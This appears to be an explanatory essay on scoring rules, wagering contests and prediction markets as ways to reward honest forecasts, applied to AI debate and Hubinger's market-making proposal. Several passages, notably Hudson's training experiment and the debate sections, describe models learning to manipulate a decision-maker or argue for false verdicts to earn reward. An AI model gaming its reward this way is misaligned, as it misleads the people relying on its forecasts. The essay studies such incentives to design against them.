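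Suppose Alice reports 0.7, Bob reports 0.5 and the rule uses the Brier penalty. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.25, so Alice gains 0.16 from Bob. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.25, so she loses 0.24. Alice believes her own forecast, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04. In general, an honest forecaster with belief p expects to gain (p − r)² from a rival who reports r. Bob, who believes 0.5, also expects to gain 0.04. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) proves that two forecasters who disagree also both expect to gain under a logarithmic score.

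Kilgour and Gerchak also allow a sponsor to pay each forecaster a fixed subsidy, which does not change anyone's best report. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007) describes this arrangement as a pool of rewards that the organizer fixes in advance, possibly at zero.

A fixed total does not by itself make forecasters honest. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider splitting a prize in proportion to scores, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Suppose Alice believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and Bob reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, Bob scores 0 and Alice takes the whole prize, even if her own forecast was poor, so her report affects her share only if the event happens. Reporting 0.8 instead of her true belief of 0.5 raises her expected share from 71% to 74%.

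### Wagers and fixed beliefs

*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) describes contests in which each player chooses how much to risk. A player who wagers m and scores s has a net gain of m × (s − S), where S is the average score, weighted by wagers. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no player can lose more than they wagered.

For example, suppose three players wager $10, $10 and $20 on an event and give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. If it happens, their scores are 0.99, 0.75 and 0.84, and the weighted average is 0.855. The first player gains $1.35, the second loses $1.05 and the third loses $0.30.

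Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, a player who faces two rivals and enters the same forecast under two names multiplies her total gain or loss by 4/3. The wagering rule removes this incentive to use false names, because splitting a wager between two accounts changes nothing. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), a later version of the work, proves that the Brier form of the wagering rule is essentially the only smooth rule that is unaffected by such splitting, treats all players alike, depends only on relative wagers, and always pays more for forecasts closer to the true probability.

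Racetrack betting is also zero-sum, apart from the track's fee, but it doesn't make bettors reveal their beliefs. The winners share the pool in proportion to their bets, so the best bet depends on how everyone else has bet. If $900 is on one outcome and $100 on the other, someone who thinks the popular outcome has a 60% chance should bet on the unpopular one, because a small bet on it returns about $4 per dollar on average, compared with about $0.67 for the popular one.

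Lambert and colleagues assume that players would not change their beliefs on learning what others had wagered or forecast. A player who does learn from others may gain by misreporting her belief. Her own score counts for slightly more when the total wagered is large, so if she expects others to bet more when the event is going to happen, she should report a slightly higher probability than she believes. Lambert and colleagues show that this bias disappears as each player's share of the total shrinks.

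The bias can be larger when the weight on a player's score depends on the other players' reports. In Witkowski and colleagues' four-player example, an expert believes an event has a probability of 0.8. She expects the others' reports to be higher if the event is going to happen, which gives her score an average weight of 0.6 if it happens and 0.448 if it doesn't, so her best report is 0.843. Kilgour and Gerchak's rule avoids this bias because it only subtracts the others' scores, so her report has the same effect on her payment whatever the others know.

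Another weakness of contests with three or more players is that one player can make a certain profit when the others stick to different beliefs, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. If two players report 0.2 and 0.8, their average Brier penalty is 0.34 whatever happens. A third who reports 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, and so gains 0.09 under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule without knowing anything about the event.

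The two forecasters who disagree could also cooperate. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) studies groups that coordinate their reports. If both forecasters report 0.5, their combined penalty falls from 0.68 to 0.50 whatever the outcome. When a sponsor pays each forecaster for its own score, the sponsor pays the 0.18 difference. In a zero-sum contest, the difference comes from players outside the group, so a group that includes everyone gains nothing. Two forecasters can therefore profit jointly by hiding their disagreement if each is subsidized separately, but not if they are the only players in a zero-sum contest.

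Lambert and colleagues wrote that groups, like individuals, do best when every member is honest. That holds if the group judges its expected payoff using a single shared probability, but the members of Chun and Shachter's groups disagree about the probability.

### When only the winner gets paid

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a probability of 0.70. The more accurate one wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If both report 0.70, each wins half the time. If one reports 0.75 while the other still reports 0.70, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If the payoff is instead the difference between their Brier scores, the same exaggeration lowers that forecaster's expected payoff by 0.05² = 0.0025.

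The rival has the same incentive to exaggerate. Reporting 1 wins 70% of the time against any lower report, the highest rate possible, and ties against another report of 1. So reporting 1 does at least as well as any other report, whatever the rival does. Both forecasters should therefore say that the event is certain, and they would say the same if they believed its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

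Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model a forecaster whose reward mixes a proper score with a bonus for beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should usually report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, and so will look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated. A decision-maker who knows about the incentive can correct for it, as long as different beliefs still lead to different reports.

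How much a forecaster must exaggerate to win depends on what the rival reports. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9 wins 20% of the time by being honest. Witkowski and colleagues point out that she could win 80% of the time by reporting more than 0.9. They also quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games. He had modelled both the games and "what the competitors are likely to submit", then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

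Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize and a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. If there is one event and the rivals' reports are held fixed, a forecast either always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible forecasts and only these four patterns, many forecasts must have the same chance of winning.

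Their solution is a lottery in which each of two forecasters has a chance of winning equal to one half plus half the difference between its score and its rival's. In the first example, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.875%. The lottery thus creates the same incentives as paying out the score difference, but the worse forecaster often wins. If the true probability is 0.7 and the reports are 0.7 and 0.5, the better forecaster wins only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest between two forecasters on one event can do better.

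With many independent events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the better forecaster has a 52% chance of winning each lottery, they need about 1,700 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. A developer training models doesn't need a lottery, because the reward can be the score difference.

### Forecasts that influence a decision

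The guarantees so far assume that forecasts don't affect the events they are about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) examines what happens when somebody acts on them. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk normally and a 20% risk with extra care. A predictor gets its best score by reporting exactly 70% for these patients. The unit then withholds extra care, and the prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Any higher figure would trigger the extra care and be off by more than 50 points.

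The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, and score only the one that applies. This gives the predictor a new reason to lie. If it honestly reports a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it, the unit gives the care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds the care and the expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker cannot be sure of choosing the best action.

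Hudson has two or more forecasters predict the results of every action and pays each one its score minus the others' average score. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. The table shows the results when two forecasters both correctly report a 90% risk if no extra care is taken.

| Forecast risk with extra care | Unit's choice | Expected penalties, if each is paid for its own score | Expected rewards under score differences |
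|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% | Extra care | 0.16 each | 0 each |
| Both say 95% | No extra care | 0.09 each | 0 each |
| One says 20%, the other 95% | Extra care | 0.16 and 0.72 | +0.56 and −0.56 |

If each forecaster is rewarded for its own score, it is an equilibrium for both to lie. A forecaster that switched to the truth would prompt the extra care and raise its own penalty from 0.09 to 0.16. Honesty is also an equilibrium, but both forecasters prefer the dishonest one. If each is instead rewarded for the difference between its score and the other's, lying together gains them nothing, because a more predictable outcome improves both scores equally. Either forecaster can then gain 0.56 by telling the truth, so lying together is no longer an equilibrium.

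Hudson proves in general that honesty is an equilibrium under this arrangement and that the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that every forecaster's expected reward is zero in equilibrium. If one forecaster had made a bad action look best, another could expect a positive reward by predicting that action's results honestly, without changing the choice. If the forecasters had all made the best action look worse than it is, one of them could expect a positive reward by describing it honestly and causing the decision-maker to choose it. Neither situation can therefore be an equilibrium.

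The decision-maker may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two forecasters, the theorem also holds if the decision-maker averages the forecasts. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that averaging still works if forecasters can form groups, because all the others can act together against a liar. Collaboration between some forecasters helps honesty here, whereas it leads to false reports in Chun and Shachter's contests.

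Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable, because there is no outcome to score them against. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about those actions, but also no strict incentive to be accurate. The decision-maker can create a strict incentive by sometimes choosing at random among the actions it finds acceptable. Earlier work with a single forecaster required the decision-maker to have some chance of taking every action, including terrible ones.

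#### Whether only zero-sum pay works

Hudson also proves a converse. If a scoring rule treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, and works with some decision rule whatever the decision-maker's preferences are, then it must give each forecaster the difference between its own score and the others' average score. The rule can add only a term that depends on the other forecasters' predictions. That term can be a constant, so the theorem allows a fixed subsidy, and the payoffs don't have to sum to exactly zero. The theorem does rule out letting a forecaster gain from a more predictable outcome.

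The condition that the rule treat all outcomes alike matters. Hudson cites work by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which a single expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how good the result is. This scheme is not zero-sum, and it leads to the best action, but the decision-maker has to assign a value to every possible result, which is often hard.

Both theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, it can again have a motive to steer the decision. Suppose both know that the risk of death is 50% with extra care. Without extra care it is 70%, which the first forecaster knows, but the second believes it is 60%. If both are honest, the unit gives extra care and neither gains anything. Now suppose the unit averages the forecasts and the first forecaster falsely says that extra care is always fatal. The average risk is then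 75% with extra care and 65% without, so the unit withholds it. The lie is not scored because extra care is never given, and the first forecaster gains 0.01 because its rival underestimated the risk without extra care. Using the more favourable forecast would block this lie, but the unit would then rely on whichever forecaster was too optimistic by mistake. Hudson lists differences in information as a subject for future work.

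#### The training experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson deliberately let training account for each forecast's effect on the decision, so that models would learn to manipulate the decision if doing so increased their reward.

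Hudson trained one group of models for accuracy alone and the others on score differences. Of these, some competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. For the rest, Hudson produced two different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of the network.

The models trained only for accuracy were the most accurate about the action the decision-maker chose, because they had steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either zero-sum method, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the decision-maker's results improved for longer and reached a higher level.

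A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy removed the behaviour about as well as training where forecasts couldn't affect decisions. Competing with two differing forecasts removed it faster and more completely than that baseline, though the difference between the two zero-sum methods was not statistically significant. The findings were similar when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two of them. The models were small networks predicting made-up outcomes, so the experiment tests the incentive but doesn't show whether language models would respond to it the same way.

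A model that competes against an identical copy always receives a reward of zero, but it still learns because training responds to how the reward would change if the model's forecast changed while the copy's stayed fixed. A more accurate forecast would beat the copy, so training pushes the model towards accuracy. Changing the decision would affect both scores equally, so training doesn't push the model to manipulate it.

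### Rewards based on what other agents do

Sometimes there is no outcome to score forecasts against. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how a designer could reward AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. Two of its constructions, neither of them zero-sum, use one agent's behaviour to judge another's.

The first scores each agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report. In an example, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents see a high signal. If it is 0, one of them, picked at random, sees a low signal and the other a high one. An agent with a high signal therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other's is high too, and an agent with a low signal is sure that the other's is high. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and applies a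 quadratic score. If the other agent is honest, the expected scores are:

| Agent's true signal | Expected score for reporting high | Expected score for reporting low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Low | 7/9 | 1 |

Honesty raises the score by 2/9 in both cases. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if agents with different information always have different beliefs about each other, scores like these can lead them to follow any feasible policy. The proof requires free and unlimited rewards, so that the designer can make the gain from honesty larger than any other motive. The designer also has to know what each type of agent believes about the others.

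The example also has a dishonest equilibrium, in which one agent always reports high and the other always reports low, whatever their signals. If either agent changed its report, its score would fall, from 1/9 to −1 for the first and from 1 to 7/9 for the second. In this equilibrium, the designer always concludes that the state is 0 and is wrong half the time. Observing the outcome would expose this error, because an agent's score would no longer depend on matching the other agent's report.

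In the second construction, two agents know the correct value of some quantity, and each acts by choosing a number. The designer wants both numbers to be correct, but each agent prefers to miss by a certain amount, its bias. The designer doesn't know the biases, but does know that they are in opposite directions and how the size of one depends on the size of the other. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend only on the gap between the two numbers and bring both as close to the correct value as the designer wants.

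In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite. Suppose one agent wants its forecast to be 1 too high and the other wants its forecast to be 1 too low. The construction then gives both agents the same penalty, a multiple of the squared gap between their forecasts. With a multiple of 4.5, the forecasts end up 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, and the combined squared error falls from 2 to 0.02.

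The agents in this case share a penalty for disagreeing, though Bergemann and colleagues describe this as competition. The penalty works because the midpoint between the answers the agents want happens to be correct. If both wanted an answer that was 1 too high, they would agree on the same wrong number and incur no penalty. Two copies of one AI model would probably share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design rewards when the two biases have no known relationship, which seems more likely with AI systems.

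### Applying the rules to debate

Score differences don't keep debaters honest if the outcome they predict is the judge's verdict, because debaters can change the verdict by arguing. Suppose two debaters say that the judge will answer "yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and then argue their cases. Under Brier score differences, the first gains 0.15 if the answer is "yes" and loses 0.45 if it is "no", so it has a reason to argue for "yes" whatever the truth is. Subtracting the opponent's score cancels any benefit the two share from making the verdict more predictable, but each debater can still gain by moving the verdict closer to its own forecast. Hudson's result avoids this problem only because its forecasts can affect which action the decision-maker takes, but not the outcome of a given action.

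Even when the outcome is observed, two equally informed forecasters expect to gain nothing from each other, since (p − r)² is zero when their beliefs match. If they have to work to find information, they can expect to lose. Suppose both start at 0.5, and either can learn the answer by doing work that lowers their own payoff by 0.1. If only one learns it, that forecaster gains 0.25 from the other, for a net gain of 0.15. If both learn it, neither gains from the other and each loses 0.1. Once in the contest, each does better by doing the work, whatever the other does, so both do it. If they foresee this, both would rather stay out.

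Paying each forecaster a fixed fee of more than 0.1 would make it worth taking part, without changing what either reports. A developer can simply enter a model in the contest, so getting forecasters to take part is mainly a problem in contests between people.

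## Market makers that pay for information

In an ordinary betting market nobody has to bet, and a rational trader may refuse every bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved what is now called the no-trade theorem. It applies to rational traders who start with the same beliefs and have already made any trades worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. If these traders then receive private information, they never agree to trade, however much their information differs.

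Suppose everyone gives a claim a probability of 0.5. Alice then sees a test result, which raises her probability to 0.8 if it is good and lowers it to 0.2 if it is bad. She offers Bob 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. Bob knows she would make this offer only after a good result, so he also raises his probability to 0.8 and declines. He would sell for 0.8, but Alice would expect no profit at that price.

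If two traders who care only about expected profit both accept a bet, each expects a profit of at least zero given what it knows. Each one's expected profit, averaged over everything it might have learned, is then also at least zero. The traders started with the same beliefs, so they calculate these averages with the same probabilities. One's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages sum to zero, and both must be zero.

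In the previous section, the forecasters who disagreed could both expect to gain because neither changed their beliefs after seeing the other's. A developer can enter a model in a market, but a model that learns from other traders' offers can still choose not to trade.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways around the theorem. The first relies on people who trade for reasons other than information and lose money to those who have it, but a trader who alone knows something then earns more by revealing it gradually. The second is for a sponsor to fund a market maker that loses money on average, which gives even a single trader a reason to reveal what it knows.

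### Hanson's logarithmic rule

The standard market maker of this kind comes from Robin Hanson. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), anyone may replace the current forecast with their own, as long as they pay the previous forecaster's score and accept the score of their own forecast. If a trader changes the probability of the outcome that occurs from r to r′, its profit is

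b ln r′ − b ln r = b ln(r′/r).

The number b sets the stakes. A trader that reports only once can't affect r, so it maximizes its expected profit by maximizing its expected logarithmic score, which it does by reporting its true belief. With b = 1, a trader that believes 0.8 and finds the price at 0.5 expects to earn 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 by moving the price to 0.8. If it moved the price to 0.9 instead, it would expect to earn only 0.148.

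In practice, such markets often sell tickets instead of asking for forecasts. Let c_i be the number of tickets sold that pay 1 if outcome i happens. The market maker uses a cost function,

C(c) = b ln(Σ_j e^(c_j/b)),

and charges C(c′) − C(c) to anyone whose trade changes the numbers from c to c′. The price of a very small purchase is the rate at which C rises as c_i does:

p_i = e^(c_i/b) / Σ_j e^(c_j/b).

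Taking logarithms gives b ln p_i = c_i − C(c). If outcome i happens, a trader's profit is the number of winning tickets it bought minus what it paid, which is the change in c_i − C(c). This equals the change in b ln p_i, so the ticket version and the forecast version pay the same.

The sponsor's loss equals the traders' total profit. If trades move the price of the outcome that occurs from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂, and so on up to p_T, that total is b ln(p₁/p₀) + b ln(p₂/p₁) + …, which simplifies to b ln(p_T/p₀). The final price is at most 1, so if the n outcomes start with equal prices of 1/n, the sponsor loses at most b ln n, however many people trade.

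The following table shows a market on a single claim with b = 1 and a starting price of 0.5.

| | Tickets | Money | Profit if the claim is true | Profit if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | Buys 1.386 | Pays 0.916 | +0.470 | −0.916 |
| Bob moves it from 0.8 to 0.6 | Sells 0.981 | Receives 0.693 | −0.288 | +0.693 |
| Sponsor | Sells 0.405 overall | Receives 0.223 overall | −0.182 | +0.223 |

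If the claim is true, Alice earns 0.470, Bob loses 0.288 and the sponsor pays the difference of 0.182. The sponsor could have lost at most ln 2, or 0.693. If Bob had instead raised the price to 0.95, he would have earned 0.172 on top of Alice's 0.470, and the sponsor would have paid 0.642. Both traders would have gained by improving the forecast. Under competitive scoring rules, which use score differences, Alice would have lost to Bob.

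A designer could use the same formula to pay debaters for moving the judge's belief toward the truth. In the earlier contract example, the contract is valid only if all four clauses are, the judge starts with a belief of 1/16 that it is valid, and each debater has two turns. Showing that a clause is valid doubles the judge's belief and earns the debater b ln 2, while an irrelevant fact earns nothing. Both debaters would therefore spend both turns on clauses, and the judge would become certain that the contract is valid. Zero-sum payoffs left the judge at 1/4 because one debater gained from the judge's doubt. The designer would pay a total subsidy of b ln 16, and somebody would eventually have to find out whether the contract was valid.

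The subsidy can also pay for research. In the zero-sum contest at the end of the previous section, two forecasters each paid 0.1 to learn an answer and ended up worse off. With Hanson's market maker, b = 1 and a starting price of 0.5, whoever reports the answer first earns 0.693 and the other earns nothing. If each is equally likely to be first, each expects to gain 0.347 − 0.1 = 0.247. Both therefore have a reason to take part, although the sponsor is paying for the same work twice.

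A larger b pays more for each improvement and makes the price harder to move, but it raises the sponsor's maximum loss in proportion. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) shows that for a given maximum loss, no market maker is harder to move than all others at every price. The sponsor's loss also depends on the starting price. A sponsor who is 90% sure of a claim and starts the price at 0.9 expects to pay at most 0.325b if that confidence is justified, but could lose 2.303b if the claim is false.

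Hanson's rule can also cover combinations of claims without raising the market maker's maximum loss. Ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so the maximum loss is b ln 1,024. This equals 10b ln 2, the total maximum loss on ten separate markets. Traders could then bet on one claim conditional on another, which would provide the kind of information the estimator supplies in prover-estimator debate. With many claims, however, updating the prices can take impractically long.

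### Paying for a wrong verdict

Now suppose the claim in the table is false, but a mistaken judge settles it as true. The payments are the same as before, because a market that settles on a judge's verdict pays traders to forecast that verdict. Alice earns 0.470 for moving the price away from the truth, Bob loses 0.288 for moving it part of the way back, and the sponsor pays 0.182 for a less accurate price.

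If the traders also argue before the judge, the subsidy can give them a shared interest in a false verdict. Suppose two debaters know a claim is false, but the truth is hard to explain. If both argue against the claim, the judge rejects it 70% of the time. If both argue for it, the judge accepts it 95% of the time. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and ends at the true probability of the verdict. With b = 1, the market maker then pays the debaters an average total of 0.082 if they are honest and 0.495 if they lie. They earn more by lying because the lie makes the verdict easier to predict.

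Score differences would cancel this shared gain, but Hanson's rule doesn't, so the case for a subsidy depends more heavily on having ground truth.

### When traders reveal at once and when they wait

Under Hanson's rule, a trader that trades only once does best by being honest, but one that can trade again might mislead the others first and then profit by correcting the price. Yiling Chen and colleagues study this in a game where Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and each has some private information.

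Each trader is honest on its last turn because it has no later trade to profit from. The final price therefore reflects everything both traders know, which fixes their total expected profit. The sponsor's money makes this total positive, but Alice and Bob still have opposed interests in how to divide it. Alice's expected profit is the total minus Bob's, so Alice does best by leaving Bob as little as possible to add.

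How she does that depends on how their information combines. The table gives the average profits for b = 1 when two traders report honestly, one after the other.

| Information | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate test of the same claim, right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| Each sees one coin, and the claim is that both landed heads | 0.216 | 0.347 |

With the two tests, the second result partly repeats the first, so it is better to bet first. Chen and colleagues prove that honest, immediate betting is the only equilibrium whenever the traders' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. In their example, each customer sees whether a product breaks within a month. The product has a 1% chance of breaking if the manufacturer used good materials and a 10% chance if it used poor ones. Each customer's experience is evidence about the materials, but adds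 less than it would alone.

In the coin example, one trader's information makes the other's more valuable, because once Alice reveals a head, Bob's coin determines the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium when the signals are independent of one another and together determine the outcome, as votes determine an election.

They also show how bluffing can work in the coin game. In their example, Alice must either bet honestly on her first turn or bet as if she had heads. The price starts at 0.25, and an honest trader with heads moves it to 0.5. Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the claim is false. If she is honest, she moves the price to 0 and earns 0.288. If she bluffs, she moves it to 0.5 and loses 0.405. Half the time, Bob has heads and raises the price to 0.75, and Alice then earns 1.386 by moving it to 0. Otherwise, Bob has tails and moves the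 price to 0 himself. On average, bluffing also earns Alice 0.288.

In equilibrium, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob expects this, so he raises the price only to 0.75. If he trusted her completely, he would raise it to 1, and she could make an unlimited profit by correcting it.

Alice would earn more, 0.347 on average, if she left the price alone on her first turn and let Bob report honestly, but this example rules that out. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, find the equilibria of such games when traders are free to wait like this. A trader whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished. Gao and colleagues compare the traders' information to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and call this delay probably the least desirable outcome for a market. They also mention a laboratory study by Jian and Sami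 in which people behaved as the theory predicts when everyone knew the order of trading in advance.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) generalizes the distinction. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and complements if each is worth more. If the traders' signals are strong enough substitutes, traders reveal everything at their first opportunity in every equilibrium. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) similarly summarizes the research as showing that traders rush to report substitutes and delay reporting complements.

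Chen and colleagues suggest paying less for later trades. With this discount, the price in a market of unlimited length converges exponentially to the one that would reflect all the traders' information. Without the discount, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite time when the traders' signals are independent. How fast the price converges depends on the discount and on how complementary the information is.

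Arguments in a debate can be substitutes, like several studies with the same finding, or complements, like the steps of a proof, where one step may persuade nobody until the others are in place. A debater that alone knew a crucial step might withhold it until its opponent had no turns left. Debaters that are copies of one model would have less reason to wait, because traders who all know the same facts compete to use them first. Training can also reward each statement without regard to later rewards, and a trader that ignores its later trades reports honestly on every turn.

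### Markets that never learn the answer

All these guarantees depend on an outcome to settle the bets. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the market's last forecast instead. Participants report in turn, seeing all earlier reports, and after each report the market closes with a small, fixed probability. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives the expected value of Hanson's payment, treating the last forecast as the true probability. If the last forecast is 0.9, someone who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 receives 0.9 × 0.470 − 0.1 × 0.916 = 0.331.

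Scoring a forecaster against the last forecast can reward honesty because a rational forecaster can't predict which way someone who knows everything she knows, and more, will revise her forecast. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reports it honestly and expects later participants to be honest, she also expects the last forecast to average 0.7. Scoring her against that forecast therefore gives her the same incentive as scoring her against the truth.

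However, her own report influences the last forecast. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree exactly, so she might exaggerate to make later participants more confident. The gap of k participants prevents this by allowing enough new information to arrive to outweigh her report. If every participant has a signal that is right 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula for k requires a gap of six participants. The gap must be larger if two of a participant's possible signals are hard to tell apart, because she could then more easily pass one off as the other.

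Under these rules, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any participant who deviates alone does worse. The proof assumes that participants are rational, share a prior and have signals that are independent once the truth is fixed. Each signal must also carry a minimum amount of information, and none may be conclusive. The sponsor's loss is limited because everyone is scored against the same final forecast. Paying each participant according to the report k places later would be quicker but would remove that limit.

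Honesty is one of several equilibria. In another, everybody repeats the starting price, so nobody improves on anybody else's forecast and the payments are zero. Everybody could also swap "true" and "false". This pays as well as honesty if the price starts at 0.5, although Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects to calling this a market, because it is closer to peer prediction, in which people earn more when their reports help to predict those of others. It is more critical of running an ordinary prediction market and settling it at its own final price. Such a market is a bubble, since the value of a ticket depends only on what traders expect other traders to think. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled this way when the replications took too long, and it had predicted 75% of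 the results correctly. Its accuracy is not evidence for the method, because the traders had expected the market to settle on the real results.

The independence assumption is a serious obstacle for AI debaters because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A long series of copies that share a false belief would confirm each other's forecasts and collect the reward. Adding more participants wouldn't help unless they brought different evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues leave open what happens when signals aren't independent, for example because gathering information takes effort, and they call for experiments.

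#### Paying for evidence

A market price gives a probability without the reasons for it. A trader who knows the answer can move the price straight to 1 and collect the whole reward without explaining anything. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) therefore also pays traders for evidence. It keeps Hanson's formula but lowers b as the quality of the evidence submitted so far increases.

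Suppose a trader submits evidence that lowers b from 1 to 0.8 and leaves the price at 0.5. She receives 0.8 ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0.139, whichever way the claim settles. In general, the expected payment for evidence is the fall in b multiplied by the entropy of her forecast, which measures its uncertainty and is highest at 0.5. If her forecast were 0.95, the same evidence would earn her 0.040 on average. The sponsor loses at most the starting value of b times ln n.

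If the outcome eventually becomes known, each trader does best by reporting her true belief and submitting all her evidence. The proof covers one trade at a time, so it doesn't rule out that traders who can return would wait.

Hossain and colleagues also describe a version for questions that never get an outside answer. Their main example is judging which of several language models is best at a task, using test questions as evidence. After K questions, the market picks a winner at random, giving each model a probability proportional to e^(θ/τ), where θ is the share of questions it answered correctly. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is.

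The randomness is meant to discourage a trader who has bet on one model from withholding the questions it gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding questions can change a trader's own forecast of the result, summed over all the models, by at most her share of the K questions divided by τ.

This protection makes the result much less informative. Suppose two models compete and one trader holds 10 of the 100 questions. To stop her changing either model's chance of winning by more than 0.05, τ must be at least 1. At that temperature, a model that answers every question correctly beats one that answers none only 73% of the time.

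The guarantee about profits needs even more randomness. With a starting b of 1, Hossain and colleagues' bound keeps the possible gain from withholding evidence below 0.05 only if τ is about 9, and the perfect model then wins just 53% of the time. A trader who knew it was perfect would expect to earn less than 0.002 by moving the price from 0.5. The bound may well overstate the gain from withholding, since the payment for evidence discourages it, but at this temperature traders have almost no other reason to take part.

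Hossain and colleagues answer that the sponsor may care more about the evidence than the random result. If traders submit all their evidence, the sponsor can count which model answered more questions correctly. Somebody still has to check that the evidence is genuine. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model by default and letting traders stake money to dispute its decisions.

### AI safety via market making

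Evan Hubinger proposed a training method that uses the market idea differently, in *AI safety via market making* (2020). Its aim is to predict what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. For a yes-or-no question, it trains two models, a predictor and an adversary:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
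3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing, and the judge then answers in the light of all the arguments.

Training penalizes the predictor for the distance between each prediction and the judge's final view, and rewards the adversary for how far each argument moves the prediction. Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

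Hubinger got the idea by imagining a trader who can influence the event it bets on. If "yes" tickets cost 0.6, a trader who can raise the probability to 0.9 makes an average profit of 50% by buying them. A trader who can lower it to 0.3 makes 75% by buying "no" tickets at 0.4. The trader therefore wants to move the probability as far as possible from the price. If the price is stable, no available action would change the probability much. When the actions are arguments and the event is the judge's answer, a stable price should be the view the judge would reach after hearing all the arguments.

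The adversary is rewarded for moving the prediction of the judge's final view. A lie that would fool the judge for a moment therefore earns nothing if the predictor forecasts that a later argument will expose it. Hubinger would also let the adversary question and inspect the version of itself that wrote an earlier argument, so that lies are more likely to be exposed.

#### Who pays, and for what

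| | Zero-sum debate | Hanson's market maker | Hubinger's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two opponents | Any number of traders | A predictor and one adversary that argues either side |
| What sets the probability | The judge | A fixed formula that follows the trades | A trained model that tries to anticipate the arguments |
| What earns a reward | Persuading the judge | Improving the price, measured against the outcome | Moving the prediction in either direction |
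| Who bears the cost | The losing debater | The sponsor, up to b ln n from a uniform start | Nobody; the training program creates the reward |

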